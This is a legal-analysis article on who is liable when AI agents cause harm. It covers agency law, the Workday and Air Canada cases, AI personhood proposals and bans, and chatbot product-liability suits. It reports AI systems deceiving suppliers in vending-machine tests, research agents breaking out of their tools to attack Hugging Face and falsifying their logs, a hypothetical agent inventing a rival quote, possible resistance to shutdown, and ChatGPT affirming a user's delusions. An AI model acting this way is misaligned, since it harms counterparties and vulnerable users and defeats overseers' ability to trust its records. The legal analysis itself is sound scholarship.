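The flour mill could try the same claim, negligent misrepresentation, against the bakery. The claim covers purely financial losses and does not require intent to deceive. The mill would have to show that the bakery took too little care over what its purchasing agent said, and that the mill was justified in believing it. The mill may struggle to show that it was justified, because American courts often expect businesses bargaining with each other to look after themselves. Some states also limit the claim to defendants who supply information professionally or have a special relationship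 with the plaintiff.

### In the Workday case, the alleged agent is the company

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected for all of them. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

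The federal laws against discrimination in hiring mainly bind employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. But those laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed Mobley to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the companies that used its software.

The alleged agent is Workday, a corporation, and its principals are the employers that delegated part of their hiring to it. Workday allegedly used its software to do that work. Many summaries wrongly describe the judge as recognizing AI as an agent. The mistake is easy to make because the judge wrote that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating a task to "an automated agent" and delegating it to a live human.

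Lin asked whether the employers had delegated a function that employers traditionally perform themselves. Mobley alleged that Workday's software performed a traditional part of hiring by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A spreadsheet that only sorts applicants by an employer's own criteria would not make its maker an agent. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because the complaint did not plausibly allege that Workday meant its software to discriminate. Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, regardless of intent.

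Agency law tends to burden the deployer of an AI system, but the court in Mobley used it to reach the developer. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes the same arrangement in a hypothetical about LitAI, a literary agency whose AI pitches authors' books to publishers. An author's legal agent would be LitAI, the company. The software could not be even a subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests above LitAI's. Software has no assets to pay with, and it follows its developer's instructions over its user's.

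In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary certification to a nationwide collective action on the age claim. Applicants aged 40 or over can join by opting in if Workday's platform denied them a recommendation after September 24, 2020. Workday had told the court that its software had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired the year before. The next step was to identify and notify the people who could join. The certification is provisional, so Workday can later ask the court to break up the collective. Neither the 2024 ruling nor the 2025 orders decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

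### Authority, and how the Restatement treats software

If Air Canada's chatbot had been a person, a court would have first considered whether it had authority to act for the airline. An agent's actual authority covers the principal's instructions and anything else the agent could reasonably believe the principal wanted. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* gives the example of an assistant whose boss wants an urgent document delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although the post office would have charged $75. The boss never mentioned FedEx or set a budget, but the boss has to pay because the urgency makes the choice reasonable.

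Apparent authority, which depends on what the principal led outsiders to believe, can cover more of an agent's acts. *Acting with AI* illustrates the difference with a 2026 newspaper report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

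Nobody would reasonably read a request for meetings as permission to spend $31,000, so actual authority is hard to find here. The organizers would have to argue that Heyneman, by letting the agent negotiate for him, led them to believe it could make the deal. A court could decide that question without determining what the software believed. Actual authority, by contrast, depends on the agent's belief, and *Governing AI Agents* notes that establishing what an AI system "knows" is still an open scientific problem.

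The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) avoids the problem in a comment on section 1.04, according to which a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt points out that "at present" leaves room for a different rule later. He adds that the Restatement cites only one article in support and ignores earlier scholarship that took the opposite view.

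This rule can leave companies more exposed to liability, because if a program is an instrument, whatever a company does with it is the company's own act. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was off duty, but that defense doesn't apply to an instrument. *Moffatt* follows the same logic. The disadvantage for plaintiffs is that an instrument has no knowledge, so a claim such as fraud requires a human being who knew the truth.

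In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court took that human to be the programmer. A failure at a cryptocurrency exchange had caused trading software to make deals at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether the party that profited had known of the mistake, the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. This approach works for software that follows fixed rules, as this software did, but it would work badly for the flour agent, because no programmer wrote an instruction to invent a rival offer.

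Two official papers from 2026, both summarized in Solicitors Journal, start from the position that only legal persons can be liable. In July, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of leading practitioners and academics, published a non-binding statement on AI harms under the law of England and Wales. The taskforce considers vicarious liability difficult to apply directly to AI systems because they are not persons. However, an employer may still be vicariously liable if a human employee causes harm by using AI at work.

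Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper in May that collected views without reaching firm conclusions. According to both the paper and the British statement, contract and negligence law will probably handle many cases after some adaptation. Businesses can agree in advance who pays for an agent's mistakes, but their agreement usually doesn't help an injured person who isn't party to it. The Singapore paper also discusses strict liability like that in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century English case about dangerous things that escape from someone's land. Under this rule, victims would not have to find someone who acted knowingly or carelessly. Critics object that careful companies would pay as much as careless ones, and that the rule might discourage people from using AI agents at all.

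### The employee who works for himself

If a court nevertheless treated an AI system as an employee, the company's liability would depend on the scope of employment, which can include acts the employer has forbidden. A bakery's purchasing clerk who lies to a mill to get cheap flour is doing her job badly, but still for the bakery. If she lies to pocket the difference, she is acting only for herself, which puts her outside the scope of employment under the Restatement's general rule. Lawyers call a serious departure of this kind a "frolic," after an 1834 English case about a servant driving his master's cart, and a minor one a "detour."

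This limit gives companies an awkward defense when their AI deceives people. Suppose the purchasing agent deceives both the mill and the bakery so it can divert money to buy computing power for copies of itself. The bakery could argue that the agent was on a frolic, and stronger evidence that the system was scheming for its own ends would strengthen that defense. In California, section 1714.46 might block the argument, but the bakery would reply that it was disputing part of the plaintiff's case rather than raising a defense.

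When an AI system lies to an outsider, older law offers a good answer. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a law firm's clerk tricked a widow into signing her property over to him. The firm gained nothing, but the House of Lords held it liable because it had put the clerk in a position to deal with clients on its behalf. The Restatement has a similar rule for agents who deceive people while acting with apparent authority. The mill could use this rule because the bakery had given its agent a mailbox and sent it to negotiate. Hugging Face could not, because it never relied on anything the July attackers said on OpenAI's behalf.

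Some courts also put less weight on the employee's motive. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship turned some wheels on the drydock that held it, and part of the dock sank. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because harm from sailors coming and going was a foreseeable risk of its activity. Under this approach, a company that uses AI systems known to deceive would have difficulty arguing that the deception was unrelated to its business. An AI system also has no life outside work that could give it a private motive.

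*Acting with AI*, published in June 2026, accepts the comparison with a frolic but moves the liability to the developer. It distinguishes three types of interaction:

- In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a search engine, and ordinary product law applies.
- In collaborative planning, either the person sets a goal and the AI chooses the means, or the AI makes a recommendation and the person carries it out. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, fall into this category.
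- In autonomous drift, the AI replaces the user's goal with another. The user is no longer vicariously liable, and the developer is strictly liable for designing a system that could drift without checking back.

A court would tell drift from planning by checking the agent's log for a chain of stated subgoals that connects the user's request to the harmful step. The flour agent's lie has such a chain, because a fake quote is a means of getting cheap flour. The paper would then compare the agent to an independent contractor, whose methods a client is generally not liable for. The bakery might therefore escape liability unless it had controlled or approved the agent's methods, and liability would shift toward whoever built or configured the agent without adequate limits. Kolt quotes a warning from the philosopher Matthew Oliver that rules of this type, which attach more liability to more control,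 give operators a reason to control their AI less.

The July intrusion fits the scheme poorly. OpenAI was both user and developer, and it had never sold the research model, so strict product liability would be hard to apply. The intrusion was arguably not drift, since the agents attacked Hugging Face to succeed at the test they had been given. The log is also of limited use against deception, because it contains the agent's own account of what it was doing, and some of the July agents falsified their records. *Acting with AI* would let courts hold missing or self-serving logs against the company that controls the logging. That is sensible when a company keeps poor records, but it helps less when the record is complete and the agent has lied in it.

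### Whether anyone can supervise an AI agent

An employer can also be liable for its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. The frolic defense does not apply to this claim, because the wrong is the employer's carelessness, whatever the agent's purpose. The claim would work even if the law never recognized software as an agent, since a company can be careless in choosing and supervising a tool.

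Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply these duties to AI. A company that picks an unsuitable agent for a task may be liable for negligent selection. They think the failure is more likely to count as negligent supervision if that agent then hands parts of the task to other AI agents. They list deception and scheming among the behaviors that can stop a principal from monitoring its agent reliably.

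Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits systems as unpredictable as AI agents. For invented quotes, at least, the published vending-machine tests make it difficult for a company to claim it could not have foreseen the harm. Concealment is a greater obstacle for plaintiffs, because if an agent hides its lies so well that even a careful supervisor would have missed them, the plaintiff may fail to show that better supervision would have prevented the harm.

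Kolt argues more broadly that the usual ways of controlling agents assume the agents are human. Employers use bonuses and penalties, but an AI system does not necessarily care about money. Training it to care would give it interests that could conflict with its user's, which is the problem agency law tries to solve. Monitoring is difficult when agents work faster than people can follow and take steps people would not expect. Companies can assign other AI systems to watch them, but the monitors may have the same faults. Fines, prison and disgrace have no obvious effect on software. Shutting an agent down may be costly, or may fail if the agent resists, and an agent that valued its freedom enough to fear punishment would have a reason to resist.

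These are mostly problems with disciplining the software. A company that has to pay for its agent's lies still has a financial reason to prevent them, and Kolt suggests assigning liability according to who can prevent the harm and who can pay for it. His view that AI agents often fail through incompetence, while human agents fail through disloyalty, now seems less convincing. The models in the vending-machine tests were quite competent and made money partly by lying.

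Desai and Riedl reply that Kolt is asking the wrong thing of the law, because software does not need a motive to behave if engineers can limit what it can do. They emphasize application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed formats in which programs send each other requests. In their example, a historian tells an AI agent to buy anything on an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. The agent finds a book that two sellers' pricing programs have bid up to $24 million and tries to order it. The seller's system requests payment from the historian's bank, which declines because the price exceeds her credit limit. Unlike a human agent, who might ignore an instruction and risk being sued, the software cannot complete the purchase without the bank's approval.

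Desai and Riedl also want developers to borrow from agency law when training models. Developers commonly aim for models that are helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl would add loyalty. A loyal agent with a budget of $450 would not pay $350 for a record player that another shop sells for $300 just because the agent's developer earns a commission from the more expensive shop. They also want agents to disclose that they are AI and explain their choices, so that users can reverse a bad one.

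Their reply is convincing for online purchases, where another company's computer checks the request. But the bank only checks whether the historian can pay. If her card had a $10,000 limit, the bank might well let the agent spend $9,000 on the book. The flour case has no such check, because the mill's email system will deliver a false quote as readily as a true one. Training for honesty should help there, but the vending-machine results show that it doesn't yet help reliably.

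The July intrusion supports both sides. OpenAI's products have safeguards that appear to make such attacks much rarer, and these are the kind of engineering Desai and Riedl have in mind. But OpenAI had left these safeguards out of the test, and an API cannot restrain an agent that has found another way in.

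## Proposals to treat the AI itself as the wrongdoer

The defendants in the Air Canada and Workday cases were companies, but in 2017 the European Parliament suggested that a machine itself might one day be the defendant.

### The EU's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a non-binding resolution adopted in 2017, asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to study "all possible legal solutions" for harm that robots cause. It listed six. Most concerned money, including compulsory insurance like that for cars, compensation funds, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was to create, "in the long run", a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

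The Parliament reasoned that existing rules work when a victim can trace a robot's act to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it. If robots made their own decisions, those rules might no longer identify anyone who had to pay. The Parliament still wanted responsibility to stay with humans for the time being, and it proposed that a trainer's responsibility grow with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training. Its suggested definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so the bakery's purchasing agent, which is only software, would probably not have qualified.

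In the spring of 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter to the Commission opposing electronic personhood for robots (RENFORCE Blog, 2018). More than 150 signatories from robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (Euronews, 2018). In passages quoted by Gizmodo, they wrote that the Parliament had overrated "even the most advanced robots" and that science fiction had distorted its view of them. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model, because a robot modeled on a human being would acquire human rights, such as the right to dignity, and one modeled on a company would need humans to direct it.

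The argument that robots are overrated now looks weak. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 chose their own target, and OpenAI apparently learned of the attack only a week after it had ended. The argument about human rights was never strong, because a legislature can grant legal capacities one at a time. Companies, for example, can own property and go to court but cannot vote or marry.

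In 2019 the New Technologies Formation, a European Commission expert group, accepted that a legal person could in theory have obligations and no rights. It still considered personhood for AI unnecessary, mainly because a defendant without assets cannot pay damages. The group imagined a law that made a self-driving car, rather than its operator, liable for accidents. Victims would receive compensation only if somebody insured the car or gave it money. The car's personhood would be a formality if that money always covered the damages. If the money ran out, victims would sue whoever benefited from the car, which the group called "piercing the electronic veil".

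The group preferred to extend vicarious liability to machines. If a hospital's surgical robot injures a patient through a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen, the hospital should pay, as it would for a human surgeon's comparable misconduct.

The European Parliament reversed its position in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), which calls legal personality for AI unnecessary because the harm is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". The Parliament asked instead for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, who would have to carry insurance. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, a much wider margin than in 2017, but the regulation it requested never became law.

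*The expert group's report on liability for artificial intelligence*, an assessment of the 2019 advice, objects to the group's "radical exclusion" of electronic personhood and to its limited discussion of compulsory insurance and compensation funds. The second objection seems stronger, because insurance and funds made up most of the Parliament's 2017 list and neither requires the robot to be a person.

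### Personhood bans in US states

American state legislators have mostly tried to rule the idea out in advance. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or introduced laws denying AI systems personhood, consciousness or moral status.

| State | Status |
|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 |
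| Utah | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | SB 837 passed the legislature in April 2026; reportedly signed |
| Oklahoma | HB 3546 passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026; favorable committee report by April 20 |
| Ohio | HB 469 in a House committee; no vote as of August 2026 |
| Missouri, South Carolina, Washington | Bills pending in June 2026 |

Accounts conflict on the status of the Tennessee bill. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) confirms that it passed the legislature, and AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it. But The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June.

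Some of these measures have little to do with AI. In November 2024, voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights. Three months later, a state representative introduced a bill to stop nonhuman entities from gaining legal status, including AI, weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied their definitions from Utah's law. The Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging that law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

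Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill to prohibit AI personhood, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He says in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* that he wants to keep companies from shifting the blame for accidents, such as a self-driving car's crash, "onto the AI".

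A personhood ban alone does little to achieve that. Nobody can sue an AI system in states without a ban either, and a company can blame its software's unpredictability without claiming that the software is a person. California's section 1714.46, which does not mention personhood, addresses Maynard's concern more directly by barring the defense that an AI system acted autonomously.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from owning property, marrying or managing a company. Any attempt to hold an AI system liable would be void. Responsibility for harm that an AI system causes, directly or indirectly, would fall on "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI". Developers would be liable for defects under ordinary product law, and calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself excuse anyone.

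This could help the flour mill more than anything in current law. The clause about owners and users does not mention intent or exclude purely financial losses, so the mill might recover from the bakery without proving fraud. It is unclear whether a court would read it that way, because under another clause an owner's failure to supervise an AI system "may constitute negligence", which would be almost pointless if owners were liable for all harm anyway.

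The bill also defines an owner as anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates" an AI system, so OpenAI would count as the owner of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, whether or not it sold them. The Ohio House Technology and Innovation Committee's record lists three hearings on the bill, with the trade association TechNet testifying against it. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the 2025–2026 session ends.

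Tony Rost complains in his Regulatory Review essay that none of these measures expires or requires legislators to revisit it as the science develops. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. That uncertainty is a good reason not to settle the question of consciousness by statute, but it has little bearing on liability, since companies are legal persons even though hardly anyone thinks they have experiences.

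### Between tool and person

Several scholars want courts to ask what an AI system was trying to do, which a court can do without treating the system as a person. They disagree about whether the answer can show that the software itself committed a wrong or can only help prove that the people behind it did.

O'Keefe and colleagues come closest to treating the AI as a wrongdoer. Under their proposal, the purchasing agent could itself breach a legal duty by inventing the rival quote.

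Noam Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* describes AI agents in similar terms but does not assign them liability. In its example, a startup founder has three AI agents handle the market research, the product prototype and the investor pitch on their own. If the pitch agent's forecasts are too optimistic, it may have done something that would be fraudulent misrepresentation if a human did it. Kolt calls such agents "de facto" subjects of law because their behavior either complies with the law or violates it, whatever their legal status. Kolt points out that the frontier AI laws of California and New York already refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it.

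Ayres and Balkin define the wrong as the company's failure to meet a human standard. Gervais and Nay would let a court call the agent's email intentional but would not punish the agent.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine an AI system's goals, foresight and safeguards only as evidence about the humans who shaped it. The proposal is aimed at cases where everyone involved has an excuse. For example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates a team of smaller agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The victim cannot sue the agents, the user gave a harmless instruction, and the developer sold a general-purpose tool.

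#### Showing that the agent meant to deceive

Fraud has two mental elements that need separate proof. The speaker must know that the statement is false, or be indifferent to whether it is, and must intend the listener to rely on it.

Ayres and Balkin's presumption that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts works well for showing intent to induce reliance. It is foreseeable that a mill that hears of a cheaper offer may believe it and cut its price. But the presumption is little help in deciding whether the agent "knew" the offer was false. The mill would have been misled in the same way if the agent had misread last year's price list as a current offer.

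Gervais and Nay's approach distinguishes lies from mistakes better because it relies on patterns of behavior. The mill could ask for the records of the agent's other negotiations. If the agent invented offers only when it had no real ones, and changed its story when suppliers asked for details, it would be hard to believe that it had made an innocent mistake. The mill would need many records from the bakery or the developer, because a single email would rarely be enough.

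Mukherjee and Chang look for intent in what the developer built, such as the reward function, which scores the model's behavior during training, or the examples used to fine-tune it. Rewarding a model specifically for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence that the developer intended to infringe. A broad goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence. The purchasing agent's reward for low prices looks more like such a broad goal, so this test would probably not prove that the developer intended fraud.

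Mukherjee and Chang describe an AI system's goals as "the encoded, operational will of its human creators". That is doubtful for the behavior at issue here. OpenAI's training made it more likely that agents would break out of their assigned tools, but nothing suggests that anyone there wanted them to attack Hugging Face. When a model learns a goal its developer did not choose, that goal is much better evidence of how carefully the developer trained the model than of what the developer wanted. Mukherjee and Chang also rely on *Bank of New England*, in which a court combined the knowledge of several employees. Other courts have hesitated to infer intent that way from human employees, so they may well refuse to infer it from a reward function.

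Their argument about foresight is more promising. They argue that a developer should not be able to call a harm unforeseeable if its AI system's own records predicted it, and they compare this to a drug company whose clinical data predicted a side effect. Claude Opus 5's note about the Sherman Act in the vending-machine test and the July agents' remarks that Hugging Face was off limits are examples of such records.

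But this establishes what a developer should have known, which helps prove negligence but not a violation of a statute that requires actual knowledge. It also gives developers a reason to keep fewer records, unless a court can hold missing records against them. The agents' records may also be false. At least 96 of the July transcripts were partly false.

Mukherjee and Chang's last test is whether the safeguards were reasonable. They base it on the Learned Hand formula and the risk-utility test, so a plaintiff who reaches it is largely proving a design defect. At that stage, the model's apparent intent is one more piece of evidence that the design was dangerous.

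O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, so they can rely less on proving intent after the event. A developer could test an agent by giving it a thousand chances to win a better price with a false quote and counting how often it took them. This test would be useful even if no one agreed that the agent had intentions.

#### Who pays and who is restrained

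None of these proposals depends on the AI system to pay the victim. Ayres and Balkin, like Gervais and Nay, would seek payment from the people and companies that build or use it. Mukherjee and Chang would draw a graph of how each human, company and AI system contributed to the harm, and divide responsibility among the developer, anyone who fine-tuned the model, the deployer and the user. In the flour case, the developer might bear most of the loss for rewarding low prices without penalizing lies, and the bakery might bear some for telling the agent to get flour as cheaply as it could.

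O'Keefe and colleagues propose restraining the software itself, by training or otherwise designing it to refuse. If the agent lies anyway, the mill must still find a human or a company to sue.

### Assets, deterrence and the liability shield

Supporters of AI personhood propose giving an AI its own funds, in response to the objection that it has no money. Mukherjee and Chang describe Alicia Lai's proposal to treat advanced AI like a company with limited liability. The AI would have to carry insurance, and its human creators would be liable only for egregious conduct. Roman law had a comparable arrangement for enslaved people, who were not legal persons. A master who gave a slave a fund for doing business, the *peculium*, was liable to creditors up to its value. If he had ordered the transaction, he was liable for the full debt.

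Suppose the purchasing agent has a fund of $4,000 and cheats the mill out of $10,000. The mill collects $4,000 and turns to the bakery for the rest. If the law protects the bakery, the mill loses $6,000 because of the agent's personhood. Otherwise, the mill could have sued the bakery for the full amount from the start. A larger fund would solve the problem, but the bakery or the developer would have to provide the money.

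A shared fund would spread the cost, but it could run out if many agents failed together. For the 1,000 businesses in the Learned Hand example, a fund of $500,000 would cover an average year's losses. Because the agents all run the same model, however, an update that made them all lie could cause $10 million in losses at once, and the fund would cover only 5 percent of that. Insurers can cover such risks, at a price, if they know about them, but the European Parliament noted in 2020 that a lack of data on AI risks made it hard for insurers to design suitable policies.

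Compulsory insurance works at least as well without personhood, as with cars, which their owners insure. In cases of deception, personhood could make the insurance less likely to pay. Liability policies commonly exclude harm that the insured caused on purpose, and California's Insurance Code bars insurers from covering willful acts by the insured. If the purchasing agent were the insured and a court found that it had lied deliberately, the insurer could refuse to pay the mill. The mill would have a better chance of payment if the insured were the bakery and the bakery knew nothing of the lie.

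Deterrence is also harder than supporters of personhood might hope. Companies can't be imprisoned either, but fines affect them because their owners and managers lose money. A fine on an AI system's fund would likewise work by taking money from the people who had to refill it. Retraining the system, limiting its permissions or shutting it down would change its behavior more directly, but a court would have to order the developer or deployer to do those things, and it can give the same orders about a defective product.

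Law-following AI depends on how well the developer trains the agent to obey the law, not on the threat of punishment. In Andon Labs' tests, some of the most capable models of 2026 still lied to suppliers to make money, so a legal duty of honesty would not yet be a reliable safeguard.

Critics also fear that developers would use AI persons to avoid liability. Mukherjee and Chang cite Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's warning of a "legal black hole" that absorbs human responsibility and that nobody can effectively punish. The concern was reasonable, because besides electronic personhood, the Parliament's 2017 list included limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund.

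Making the AI a legal person doesn't have to release its maker from liability. When a delivery driver runs someone over at work, the victim can usually sue both the driver and the employer, and the driver's liability does not reduce what the employer owes. A legislature could likewise impose duties on the AI in addition to the company's own. O'Keefe and colleagues' version fits this pattern more easily than electronic personhood does, because an agent with duties but no money cannot take over anyone's debts.

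People and companies can also escape responsibility for machines that are not legal persons. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", as Mukherjee and Chang recount, and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. A ban on AI personhood would have made no difference to Uber. A company can also already try to limit what it owes for a risky AI agent by putting the agent in a subsidiary with little money. Ohio's bill would let victims pursue the parent company if they could show that it intentionally underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages.

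## Chatbot injury lawsuits: AI as a defective product in US courts

People who sue over injuries from chatbots target the company that built the chatbot and argue that the chatbot is a defective product, even though they were hurt mostly by conversation. They rarely argue that the AI itself did wrong.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app offers chatbots called Characters, which play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. According to his mother's complaint, many Characters insisted they were real people when users asked, and one that Sewell used played a licensed therapist. He mostly talked to Characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he had fallen in love with one of them. His human therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media for his decline. Sewell died by suicide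 in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the Character he had written about. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025) to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not rule on why Sewell died.

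Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which product liability law does not cover. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) trace this argument to the prevailing theory that software is not a product. Conway held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

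Courts made a similar distinction for books long before chatbots. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the information in a book is not a product.

The line between design and expression is hard to apply to a chatbot. An age check is part of the app's design, while a Character's remark about suicide looks like expression. Garcia had complained about such remarks, but Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports. A model's design makes everything it writes possible, so this reasoning could treat almost any harmful sentence as a design defect. Another judge may well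 define design defects more narrowly.

Product law also reaches companies that supply parts. Garcia alleged that Google had built the model behind Character.AI and later supplied the computing power, and Conway allowed her to sue Google as the maker of a component. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge. Google employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model by Character Technologies' founders, and Conway thought their reports could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. The plaintiffs in the Hugging Face lawsuit need to prove knowledge of a particular act, which is much harder than proving knowledge of a dangerous tendency.

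In July 2025 the court refused to let Character Technologies appeal early, and the parties settled in January 2026. According to scenarica's *The Warning Label*, the settlement was part of a package across four states and ended the case before any appeals court could review the ruling. The decision widely cited for the product theory is therefore one trial judge's ruling on a complaint, and it doesn't bind other courts.

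### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their son had died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Similar suits soon followed, and in February 2026 the court coordinated twelve cases as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, which put them before one judge without merging them into a class action. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five of the people who died, aged 16 to 48. By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases.

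No court appears to have ruled in 2026 on whether ChatGPT is a product, and the name of the proceeding does not settle the question. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) still described the question as central in December.

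A federal ruling in *Lyons v. OpenAI* left open whether ChatGPT is a product. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges in the case that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. The estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, announces on its website that Judge Richard Seeborg denied OpenAI's motion to dismiss in April 2026. That motion asked Seeborg to defer to a related case in state court. He wrote that federal courts often handle product liability questions "about new technology" to explain why he could keep the case.

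### Turning a conversation into a design defect

Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, one of the later suits, shows how lawyers describe a chatbot's conduct in terms of product law. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He had started using ChatGPT in 2023, and for months he used it at most twice a month. His use grew after OpenAI introduced its GPT-4o model in May 2024.

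On March 1, 2025, Lines wrote that he believed he was "the son of man" but felt lost and alone. ChatGPT suggested that he might have a "spiritual calling". When he worried that he was "in a crazy delusion", it called doubt "part of the journey" and compared him to Moses and John the Baptist. Later he mentioned that American Express had recorded his phone call. ChatGPT correctly replied that large financial institutions do this routinely, but added that it "could be noteworthy" that the company had told him about the recording.

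If a friend had written these messages, a lawyer would ask what the friend knew and intended. Lines's lawyers ask what OpenAI built.

| What ChatGPT did | What Lines alleges about its design |
|---|---|
| Mirrored his mood and called their bond "eternal" | Updates to GPT-4o read users' feelings and adjusted its tone to make them emotionally dependent |
| Affirmed his delusions | OpenAI built the model to maximize engagement, and later admitted that its answers had been "overly supportive but disingenuous" |
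| Ended its answers with personal questions | The questions were a feature meant to keep users talking, even when talking harmed them |
| Answered a plea for help without giving a crisis hotline | OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week |

Lines also sues for failure to warn. He alleges that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that people with mental health conditions were especially likely to become attached to a chatbot that simulates empathy. This claim does not require him to describe a better model, but he would usually have to show that a warning would have changed what he did. That could be difficult, because Lines had already suspected a delusion and ChatGPT talked him out of the suspicion. A notice on the sign-up page might not have changed his behavior.

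His best evidence for the design claim may be OpenAI's previous model. Lines describes his early exchanges with ChatGPT as "brief, functional, and forgettable." However, he was well at the time, so the model may not be the reason they differed from his later ones. Experts could test this by giving both models the same messages many times and counting how often each one affirms the delusion. Human advisers can't be tested this way, which is one advantage of treating a chatbot as a product.

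Plaintiffs often also accuse OpenAI of intent, which a defect claim doesn't require. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that OpenAI "deliberately" encouraged suicide through ChatGPT's design, according to McGuireWoods (2025). One reason to allege intent is that California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud.

### Consumer expectations and risk-utility

Besides the risk-utility test, American courts use the consumer-expectations test for design defects, which treats a product as defective if it is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines rely on this test.

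The choice of test depends on the state. Florida's supreme court prefers the consumer expectations test. California has let plaintiffs use either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and its risk-utility test is unusually favorable to them. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This burden of proof matters in AI cases because the developer has nearly all the data.

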